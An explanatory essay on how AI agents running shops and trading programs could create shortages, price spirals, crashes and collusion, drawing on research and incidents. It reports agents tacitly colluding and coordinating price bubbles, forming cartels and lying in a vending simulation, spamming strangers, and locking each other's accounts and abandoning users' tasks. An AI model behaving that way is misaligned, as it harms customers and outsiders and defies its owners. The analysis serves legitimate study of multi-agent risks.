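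This is the bullwhip effect, which business schools teach with the "beer game". Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders from the next one up. Goods take time to arrive, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In an experiment, John Sterman found that people kept ordering because they did not fully count the goods already on the way.

Language models can now play this game much better than students, but their play is inconsistent. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared agents with more than 100 students. The best set-up, which combined a small model (Qwen-3 4B) with shared data and limits on orders, cut costs by up to 80%. Many older models ran up costs about ten times as high as the human teams did. Even when customer demand was identical,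 the agents' orders varied between runs, and the differences grew over time and from the retailer to the factory. A single shop's erratic order may therefore disrupt its suppliers more than the shop itself.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) provide the clearest test of a shared signal in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. In their version of the game, a port sits between an overseas factory and an importer, and a typhoon closes it for three days in half of the runs. They gave all four firms the same warning and compared the results with runs without one. A three-day closure leaves the importer about 12 units short, so a warning of a 50% chance of closure justifies ordering about 6 extra units. The wholesaler and the retailer do not buy through the port.

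When warned that a port might close, the agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a simple rule that stocks up by the expected shortage. Most also stocked up at the wholesaler and the retailer, so several firms prepared for the same shortage. On average, the warning raised costs for all four models tested, though the increase was clear for only two, and it lowered costs for the best simple rule. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably reduce any model's costs. The agents were instructed to minimise the whole chain's costs, so selfishness does not explain the overstocking. Rival shops, each trying to avoid empty shelves, might order even more.

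Joo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which language-model buyers in a drug supply chain received early warnings of a shortage. Stockpiling more than doubled, while total supply hardly changed. If local shops did the same after a rumor about coffee, some would run out while others held months of stock.

### Would different owners' agents differ enough?

Most of these experiments give every agent nearly the same prompt, but real owners would prompt theirs differently. One café might have ten years of sales records and a cautious owner, while another might have opened last week. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude.

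The evidence partly supports this. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, switching from copies of one model to two different models cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 8%, not far above the 4% among people. Giving copies of a model different personalities, based on real people's age, job and education, also reduced agreement, though the copies still agreed more often than people did. When the models first listed up to 100 possible answers and picked one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%, so models can vary their answers more than they do by default. Lee's markets with models from four vendors also had the lowest prices, although the models' opening prices and reactions to undercutting may explain that.

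But separate records are not always independent. Two cafés on the same street share weather, roadworks and many customers, so their sales will rise and fall together. Human owners have this problem too, and they also read the same forecasts and follow the same fashions. AI could add to the problem if many shops rent an agent from one supplier, with the same standing instructions and data feeds. New shops are probably the most affected, because their agents have no records of their own and must rely on the model's built-in assumptions.

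Even a weak correlation matters when there are many sellers. Among the 100 bakeries, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors doubles the variance of the average error. The town's supply of bread is typically wrong by about 2% if the errors are unrelated, 5% at a correlation of 0.05, and 11% at 0.3. Different owners and different models could therefore remove most of the similarity between agents and still leave the town with noticeably more surpluses and shortages than it would have if the bakeries' errors were unrelated.

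## Could a market of small sellers suddenly crash or spike?

The price of a single product can spike when two sellers' programs react to each other, as happened on Amazon in 2011. A sudden crash across all of a town's shops is much less likely, mainly because customers buy goods to use them. The wholesalers, delivery services and lenders that many shops share are more vulnerable.

### A book for $23 million

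In April 2011, a biology lab in Berkeley wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how the head of the lab, Eisen, tracked the prices of the two new copies for about the next ten days and worked out the rules behind them.

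Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Nobody knows where the spiral started, but from $100 it would have gone like this:

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
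| 20 | $11,623 |
| 30 | $125,300 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

At one round a day, 52 rounds take about seven and a half weeks. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, so it needed a markup. But neither program compared its price with the cost of the book or reacted to the lack of sales.

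Two such rules push prices up if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and down if it is below 1. If bordeebook had added less than 0.17% to profnath's price, both prices would have fallen. Two shops that each undercut the other by 1% an hour would go from $20 to below $15 in 15 hours, and both would be selling at a loss if the item costs them $15. Rules that pass on only part of a rival's price change are stable. Under the earlier rule of $1 plus a third of the rival's price, if one shop mistakenly raises its price by 90 cents, the other raises its price by 30 cents, the first then adds 10 cents, and the effect soon dies out.

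A language model would probably detect an error as large as a million-dollar price for a book, but it might miss a smaller one, as when the prices set by Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers drifted far above the monopoly price.

The spiral did little harm to readers, who could buy a used copy for $35.54. A similar spiral would matter more for something like a medicine that only two local shops stock.

### The flash crash of 2010

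On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, analysed the trades of every account in that market and quote the official report by two US regulators. Together the two accounts give the following sequence, in New York time:

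1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already nervous, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its owner had told it to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time it took.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, were among the first buyers. They hold very little at a time. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500.
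3. The fast traders then sold contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) called this a "hot potato" effect.
4. All this trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose. On the three previous days its 9% rule would have meant about 530 contracts a minute on average. It actually sold about 2,700 a minute.
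5. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price had dropped by more than 5% in under five minutes.
6. The exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose, as buyers came back for what now looked like a bargain.
7. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because of investors' standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

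The exchange, CME Group (2010), disputed the blame placed on the fund, noting that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. But volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb, because the fast traders passed the same contracts around many times. The order was more than twelve times as large as the most that the fast traders and market makers together were willing to hold. The official report and the exchange can both be right about the numbers, but the comparison with holdings seems more relevant.

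Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast traders traded the same way during the crash as on the days before it. They had no duty to keep buying, and their habit of holding almost nothing was enough to leave the market without buyers. Testing the programs on a normal day would not have revealed a problem.

### When funds hold the same shares

Several hedge funds lost large amounts in the second week of August 2007, although the stock market as a whole moved much less. To investigate, the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the kind these funds used, which buys shares that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. The strategy lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple its positions would have lost about 27% over those three days.

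Khandani and Lo suspect that one large fund had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgages, and sold its shares. The sale would have moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, forcing some of them to sell too. They inferred this from prices without seeing who traded, so it remains a hypothesis, though the quick recovery fits it well.

Borrowing is what turns a loss into a forced sale. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $30 million to buy $40 million of shares, and its lender allows at most $4 of shares for every $1 of the fund's own money. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $2 million. It now has $38 million of shares but only $8 million of its own money, which supports $32 million of shares, so it must sell $6 million worth. In general,

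forced sale = loss × (leverage − 1)

where leverage is the value of the shares divided by the fund's own money. A fund that has borrowed nothing has a leverage of 1 and never has to sell. If ten funds with a leverage of 4 own the same shares, each fund's forced sale lowers the price for the other nine and increases what they have to sell.

### AI traders that learn, and some that plan

Trading programs can also make a market more fragile by learning from experience. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that know something about an asset's true value and learn to trade by Q-learning. If they all trade heavily, the price quickly reaches the true value and their advantage disappears, so each earns more when they all hold back and the price stays wrong for longer. The programs learned to hold back without communicating.

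The programs did so in two ways. In the first, which Goldstein (2026) labels "artificial intelligence", prices contain little random noise, and the programs trade cautiously until a large price move, then all trade aggressively. The prospect of this discourages any one program from trading aggressively on its own. In the second, labelled "artificial stupidity", there is a lot of noise, and a program that has had bad luck with an aggressive trade stops trying it, much as the two shops in the earlier example got stuck at the high price. Either way, other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price, so a large sale is more likely to cause a sharp fall.

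AI traders that plan ahead can manipulate prices more deliberately. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a simulated market with three groups. Some investors follow trends, buying after prices rise and selling after they fall, which makes them easy to lead. Others try to correct wrong prices but have limited money. The rest are a few well-informed AI speculators that can predict how today's trades will affect later prices. When trend-following was strong, these speculators learned to buy heavily together, wait for the trend-followers to push the price up further, and then sell together. They also did the reverse, driving the price down and buying back at the lower price.

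Coordinating a bubble is harder than keeping a shop's price high. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell just before the others. If no bubble forms, there is little profit to lose, so the threat of losing it does little to deter a speculator from breaking ranks. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using strategies triggered by price movements.

A market of short-sighted programs can still crash or spike, even though such programs could not plan a bubble. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that agents that simply learn from experience can also amplify trend-following. The paper also calculates a level of stress at which trading by market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, collapses. In a range near that threshold, a market that is still working keeps working, but one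 that has already collapsed does not recover, so removing the original stress may not be enough to restore trading.

A rival could manipulate a shop with a simple pricing rule much as it could manipulate the trend-followers. If profnath's program had no minimum price, a rival could have listed a copy of the book for $10, waited for profnath to drop to $9.98, bought profnath's copy, and then raised its own price again. Eisen admits that he and the people he talked to immediately began thinking about how to exploit such predictable sellers. This trick takes a day or two, so even an agent with a fairly short horizon might try it.

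### What the crashes had in common

Five conditions help to explain these events, though not every event had all of them.

| | Amazon book, 2011 | Flash crash, 2010 | Hedge funds, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One round a day | Seconds to minutes | Days |
| Feedback | Each price was a multiple of the other | Selling raised volume, which sped up selling | Losses led to sales, which caused more losses |
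| Similar positions | No | Fast traders all held little | Funds owned the same shares |
| Forced selling | No | Automatic orders to sell as prices fell | Probably, because of borrowing |
| Thin reserves | Two new copies | Buyers who would hold a few thousand contracts | Too few buyers for the same shares |

All three cases involved feedback and thin reserves. How fast the feedback has to run depends on how soon someone notices, which is why one round a day was fast enough in the case of the book.

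### Would it happen to shops?

Ordinary shops are well protected against the feedback that drives a financial crash. When a share price drops, some owners sell because they fear it will drop further. When the price of bread drops, people buy more and eat it rather than resell it, so a low price tends to clear the surplus. Concert tickets, trading cards and limited-edition trainers are exceptions, because many buyers intend to resell them.

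Upward spikes are easier to imagine. If customers expect a shortage of bottled water, they buy extra, and others see the emptier shelves and do the same. Meanwhile, shops' agents may raise prices, each because the others have. How long a shop can keep selling depends on its reserves. Suppose demand doubles while deliveries stay the same. A shop with four days' worth of stock runs out after four days, by which time a supplier may have sent more. A shop with half a day's worth runs out by the afternoon. An agent that has learned to meet a profit target by tying up as little money as possible in stock would choose the smaller reserve, just as the fast traders chose to hold very few contracts.

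Shops rarely have to sell because of debt. A shop that buys $1,500 of stock with $1,000 of its own money has a leverage of 1.5, so a loss of $100 would force it to sell at most $50 of stock. Few lenders check the value of a shop's stock every day. Spoilage is a more common reason for urgent sales. If every florist in a town has too many roses on the day after Valentine's Day, they will all cut their prices that afternoon. But prices stop falling once the roses are gone, and customers benefit from the lower prices.

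Physical shops also tend to adjust slowly. Staff have to change paper labels, as they did at Andon Market, and new stock takes days to arrive. The swings in the cobweb model take weeks for the same reason. Websites and shops with electronic labels can change prices without this delay.

A sudden fall in shop prices is most likely to come from an accidental price war. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described how this can happen. Suppose two cafés both charge $4 for a coffee, but neither can see the other's actual prices because each sends private discounts to its regulars. Each café's agent treats a 30% drop in its own sales as a sign that the other has undercut it, and responds by charging $3 for a month. If a week of heavy rain cuts sales that much, it starts a price war even though neither café has undercut the other. Dou and colleagues' trading programs followed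 much the same logic when they responded to a large price move with aggressive trading. Coffee drinkers benefit from the lower prices unless the price war closes one of the cafés.

### Shared suppliers, couriers and credit

The comparison with finance works better for the suppliers and services that shops share than for their sales to customers. A hundred shops may sell separately but depend on the same two wholesalers, one delivery platform and a handful of lenders. The E-mini market was also concentrated. It had more than 15,000 accounts, but the 16 that belonged to fast traders normally handled about a third of the volume.

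Suppose a wholesaler has 1,000 cases of coffee for 100 shops that need 12 each. It divides the cases in proportion to the orders, so each shop gets 10. An AI agent running a shop may foresee this and order 24 in the hope of getting 12. If every shop does the same, each still gets 10, but the wholesaler now has orders for 2,400 cases and may double its price or order far too much from the roaster. Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming. It combines feedback with thin reserves. Agents that can revise an order every few minutes could inflate the orders within an hour.

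A delivery platform has even less in reserve because it can't store deliveries. If it has 60 couriers who each make two deliveries an hour, it can handle 120 orders an hour, so 110 orders all arrive on time. But if the agents respond to a short delay by requesting two couriers for each order and cancelling the slower one, the platform gets 220 requests an hour. Some couriers set off on trips that are then cancelled, and delays get worse, which gives the agents more reason to request two couriers. Anthropic's agents did something similar when they flooded a queue with millions of requests.

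Credit can force businesses to sell when they otherwise wouldn't have to. Suppose ten gift shops each owe the same wholesaler $3,000 for candles, payable in a month, and each has $1,000 in the bank. The wholesaler's bank cuts off its loan, so the wholesaler demands its money within a week. Each shop now has to raise another $2,000. At the usual price of $20, that means selling 100 candles, but all ten shops are selling the same candles at once. If the price drops to $10, each shop needs to sell 200. This resembles the selling of shares in August 2007 quite closely.

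Whether AI agents would make such a squeeze more likely depends partly on how they behave when someone might not pay them back. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a setting where investors decide whether to take their money out of a fund. Leaving early can be sensible if others are about to leave, because the costs of paying them fall on whoever stays. Q-learning programs coordinated well in general, but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models understood the structure of the problem but held different beliefs about it, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. This suggests that a run in which every agent leaves at the same moment is somewhat less likely with language models, but that a supplier would find it harder to estimate how many of its creditors will want their money.

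Small shops can also face runs. When the Stockholm café sold a customer 300 coffee vouchers, it in effect borrowed the money. If voucher holders heard that the café might close, each would want to redeem theirs first, and the café would have to make hundreds of coffees for no new money. A closed shop may also stay closed after business recovers, like the collapsed market makers in the theoretical paper. An existing shop can stay open if it covers its running costs, but a new one must also expect to earn back the cost of opening.

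No one seems to have documented a sudden crisis among AI-run shops through any of these channels. The examples show only that the conditions for one could be present.

### Can anyone press pause?

Financial exchanges stop trading when prices move too far too fast. The five-second pause in 2010 came from a safeguard that acts when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, which set a single price from all the waiting orders. This gave buyers time to place orders before the selling continued. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%.

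Trading halts can backfire if traders rush to sell before one begins. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. A halt also protects only the market it covers. In 2010 the E-mini began to recover within seconds of its pause, while many individual shares kept falling for minutes.

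Retail has no real equivalent of a trading halt. A town's shops sell directly to their customers, not through an exchange, so nobody can stop all sales of coffee at once. Few people would want that anyway, because a parent who needs milk for the morning can't wait for the market to calm down the way an investor can wait 15 minutes to sell a share.

The closest retail equivalents limit price changes but let sales continue. After the governor declares an emergency, California generally bars sellers of essential goods from raising prices by more than 10%. This works rather like an exchange's price limit, but it can also weaken the incentive to bring in extra supplies. Germany lets petrol stations raise prices only once a day, which also stops rapid upward spirals, though petrol margins rose after the rule began. A single online shop can set a maximum price in its software, which would have ended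 the book spiral long before the price reached a million dollars.

None of these limits can replace goods that have run out. The E-mini recovered quickly because plenty of investors had the money to buy and needed only a moment to see that the price was low. But if a town's shops run out of bread because their agents all ordered too little, a pause gives the bakers time to bake more, and people still go without until they do.

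## If every agent serves its owner, does the public do well?

Agents that care only about their owners can still serve the public well if the businesses compete, customers know what they are buying, and each business bears the costs it causes. Otherwise, owners may profit at their customers' expense, push costs onto strangers, or get stuck in a contest that makes them all poorer. Making each agent more loyal to its owner does not by itself solve these problems, and it can raise prices.

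### The case for yes

Economists have a theorem, the first welfare theorem, that supports the optimistic answer. It gives conditions under which a market of self-interested people wastes nothing, in the sense that no one could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Nobody has to think of the public. But the conditions are strict:

- Buyers and sellers know the prices and quality of everything on sale.
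- No single buyer or seller can influence a price.
- Decisions have no externalities.
- There is a market for everything people care about.

The theorem does not promise fairness, since a market in which one person owns nearly everything can meet all four conditions.

Real shops nearly always break the condition that no seller can influence prices, because a café can charge ten cents more without losing every customer. Breaking it slightly may do little harm. In the standard market with four sellers, buyers and sellers together would gain most if every shop charged its cost of 1. At the competitive price of 1.33, their combined gain is still 99.8% of that maximum.

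In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason to leave decisions to individual sellers. Almost everyone knows something useful about their own time and place that a central planner doesn't, and society can use that knowledge only if the person who has it makes the decision. An AI agent could act on such knowledge if its owner passed it on, for example by mentioning that the school next door has a sports day on Thursday. But agents don't always have it. Andon Market's staff, not its agent, realised that customers would want price tags. Agents that all read the same forecast also bring less knowledge of their own to the market.

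A newer argument is that AI agents could help with externalities, such as pollution. Ronald Coase, another economist, argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately. In practice, finding each other, haggling and enforcing the agreement often cost more than the deal is worth. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of these costs. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent learns that a family with an asthmatic child charges extra for diesel fumes on its street, and either pays or takes another route. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also predicts that agents will make transactions much cheaper.

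Suppose a bakery saves $30 a day by taking its flour delivery at 5 a.m., but the lorry wakes ten neighbours, each of whom would pay $5 a day to sleep longer. A later delivery would leave the bakery and its neighbours $20 a day better off overall. Ten people are unlikely to negotiate over $20 a day, but their agents might do it for a few cents. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bakery would have to pay them $50 to save $30, so it accepts a later delivery. If the bakery has a right to make noise, the neighbours might pay it $40 a day to wait. The lorry comes later in both cases, but in the second the neighbours are $40 a day poorer. Krier accepts that someone has to decide who starts with which right, and he would leave this to existing law and democratic politics.

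Easy communication doesn't make bargainers honest, though. Each neighbour could claim not to mind the noise and hope that the others will pay. Krier suggests bargaining clubs with rules that reward members for stating their true price. But in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary scheme can in general complete every worthwhile deal unless an outsider adds money.

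When bargaining is easy, sellers can also use it to form cartels, which are successful bargains that leave out the customers. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game needed only a private channel and three rounds to agree on minimum prices.

### What a high price costs buyers

In the standard market, buyers lose more from monopoly pricing than owners gain. The demand formula implies that the average customer's benefit from the market, in money, is

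μ × ln[ exp((a − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((a − p₄)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Economists call this benefit consumer surplus. If all four shops charge the competitive price, the sum in brackets is about 59.0 and the surplus is 0.25 × 4.08, or 1.02. If they all charge the monopoly price, the sum is about 4.22 and the surplus is 0.25 × 1.44, or 0.36. Buyers therefore lose 0.66. The sellers gain 4 × (0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.48.

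With 1,000 customers and prices in dollars, buyers lose about $660 and owners gain about $480, a net loss of about $180. The 763 customers who still buy pay about $550 more in total. Another 220 stop buying, so they lose about $110 of benefit and the shops lose the roughly $70 of profit they used to make on them.

Owners are members of the public too, so their $480 counts, but the public as a whole is still worse off if every dollar counts equally. Until prices reach the monopoly level, agents that do better for their owners do more harm to buyers.

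In principle, the customers could pay the shops to go back to the competitive price. If each customer offered 55 cents, the owners would gain $550 instead of $480, and the customers would lose $550 instead of $660. This deal would waste almost nothing, but it would leave customers nearly as badly off as the cartel did. It would also reward shops for threatening to raise their prices.

### When strangers pay

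Some of the harm falls on people who never deal with the shop, like the job seekers whom one of Bottleneck Labs' agents bombarded with emails. Suppose a café's agent spends $1 to send 10,000 advertising emails, which bring in two customers worth $3 each. The café makes $5. If each recipient spends three seconds deleting the email, together they lose more than eight hours, worth about $167 at $20 an hour.

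Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that many institutions rely on practical friction. People could always have sent hundreds of comments or applications to a public office, but doing so took too much time and money. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest. The user gains a little convenience, while the restaurants turn away other guests and may end up with empty tables.

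AI crawlers competing to download training data have already accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline, according to *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

More competition between shops doesn't solve this problem. A café that sends no advertising emails gives up $5 that its rivals earn, and the people who delete the emails have no way to reward the café.

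### When owners trap each other

When each agent serves its own owner, the owners can also end up worse off. Suppose a street has two AI-run cafés, and customers who get bad service at one tend to blame all AI-run cafés. An agent that stops handling complaints properly saves its owner $30 a day but costs each café $20 a day in lost trade. Its owner therefore gains $10 a day from the change, but if both agents make it, each owner saves $30 and loses $40, and so is $10 a day worse off than if neither had.

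| | B keeps up its service | B cuts its service |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps up its service | A earns $100, B earns $100 | A earns $80, B earns $110 |
| A cuts its service | A earns $110, B earns $80 | A earns $90, B earns $90 |

Whatever B does, A earns $10 more by cutting its service, and the same is true of B. If both do what is best for their own owner, each owner earns $90 instead of $100, and customers get worse service.

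*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that the most significant safety problems among AI agents will take this form. It compares the equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its choice alone, with the "social optimum", where the players' total payoff is highest. In the café example, the total is $180 at the equilibrium and $200 at the social optimum. The cafés don't stay at the optimum because either can gain $10 by cutting its service.

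But this definition of the social optimum counts only the players. In a pricing game where only the sellers are players, that optimum is the monopoly price. Customers should want the two cafés to cooperate on service and compete on price, so training agents to be more cooperative in general could give customers better service but also higher prices.

A short horizon has mixed effects for the same reason. Under the grim-trigger formula, the two cafés can maintain good service if their discount factor is at least 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Myopic agents therefore tend to cut prices, which customers like, but also service. Good service is harder to maintain with more sellers. If there are ten cafés and each cut in service costs every café $4, the total loss per cut is still $40, but the threshold rises to 26 ÷ 36, or about 0.72.

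In another Anthropic test, agents fell into a similar trap with no money at stake. Three copies of a model shared a program, and each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock each other's accounts and shut down each other's work. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

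With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. In several runs, the agents made peace by holding a contest to see whose version of the program performed best, and the losers stopped doing what their users had asked.

### Who argues that alignment with each owner is not enough?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger noted that most technical safety research dealt with one person directing one AI system. They expected that as soon as this worked well, other people would want a share of the control and developers would sell copies. A world of many owners and many systems would then need its own solutions.

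Critch and Krueger were worried about human extinction, but they invite readers to apply their arguments to smaller harms. They don't claim to know that such a world would go badly. They find some hope in the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, but cite the flash crash of 2010 as a reason for concern. How worried we should be depends largely on how quickly people can respond. A street of cafés seems safer in this respect than a stock exchange, because problems there develop over weeks and the owners can meet.

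Hammond and colleagues make the stronger claim that even capable agents, each aligned with its owner and with almost identical goals, may together produce disastrous results. The work they cite for this is largely theoretical, so it is better evidence that this can happen than that it often does. They use "alignment" to mean alignment with an agent's owner, but note that some writers also require the agent's actions to be good. Under that definition, an agent that joined a cartel would not be aligned, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

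In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that "coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". It based this on experiments in which the agents, mostly copies of one model, did artificial tasks. The results with Mythos 5 suggest better models may at least settle some conflicts more peacefully, though Anthropic found no steady improvement from one model to the next.

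Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups, but concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. One of those studies, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical rules less well, partly because agents working on a small part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. The members of each team worked for the same organisation, so the results apply more to a shop run by several agents than to rival shops.

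Human shopkeepers also collude, bargain in bad faith and overuse what they share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges this parallel but argues that agents differ in an important way, because they can do these things without their owners asking or knowing. An agent also faces no real consequences for breaking a company's rules, whereas an employee could lose their job.

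### Can agents respect outsiders and still compete?

Developers can train agents to respect the law and other people as well as their owners. Krier describes nested limits, in which an agent may do what its owner wants only within its provider's rules, and those rules must stay within the law.

There is some evidence that training makes a difference. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that Anthropic traced Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to business-specific training and to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. Anderson slightly overstates the result in saying that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, which still formed some cartels.

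How much an agent would have to care about others to avoid causing harm depends on the harm. Suppose it counts each dollar that others lose as w dollars of its owner's money. It would refuse to send the 10,000 emails if w were above 0.03, because the café gains only $5 while the recipients lose $167. In the two-café example, it would keep up its service if w were above 0.5, even if it ignored the customers' losses.

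High prices are harder to prevent in this way. Four agents choosing only between the competitive and monopoly prices would reject the monopoly price if w were above about 0.73. But if they could also choose prices in between, they would agree to a small joint rise unless w were close to 1, because a small rise mostly moves money from buyers to owners and drives few customers away. A little concern for others could therefore stop a lot of spam but would do little to prevent high prices, so an agent probably needs a firm rule on pricing.

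Considerate agents also have to survive competition. In the café example, a café that keeps up its service may earn $80 while its neighbour earns $110, and the first café's owner may decide to copy the neighbour.

Willis and colleagues simulated this kind of copying among 512 users. They told three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be "collective" or "selfish", or something similar, and had them write strategies for three games. In the public goods game, for example, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. After each generation, every user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was slightly more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had earned more. The table gives averages at the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the group's worst possible total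 and 100% at its best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, if at least half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a resource that can run out | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users took over in the large groups, and welfare collapsed. A player loses more by contributing in a large group, getting back only about 0.03 of each unit in a group of 64, compared with half in a group of four. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well, and others copy them. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but practically never in groups of 64.

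The simulated users cared only about earnings. They had no laws to obey, no regular customers to lose and no cost of switching. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. Selection doesn't always favor selfishness. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time over several generations, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined. Selfish agents can also be good for customers on price, because a seller that undercuts a cartel often earns more than the cartel's members.

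Krier expects competition between providers to produce agents that are loyal to their users, because people will quickly identify bad agents and abandon them. That competition would do little for outsiders, who don't choose the agent. Krier's prediction also depends on users being able to tell when their agent is serving them badly.

### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. The company ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods. Asked afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which supports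 the idea that making bargaining easier can create trades people value.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

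The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people, the comparison could also have missed a modest preference for Opus. Anthropic also cautions that the price gap may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Colleagues trading their spare belongings may also care less about a few dollars than a business would.

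The price differences mostly moved money between people, so they didn't necessarily make the group poorer overall. But where margins are thin, they could determine which businesses survive. If a shop that keeps 5% of its price as profit had to pay its suppliers 12% more because they had better agents, it would lose money on every sale. The owner would notice the loss but might blame the rent or a slow month. A customer who paid $2.68 too much for a lamp would have even less reason to suspect the agent.

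## What can owners, platforms and buyers do about it?

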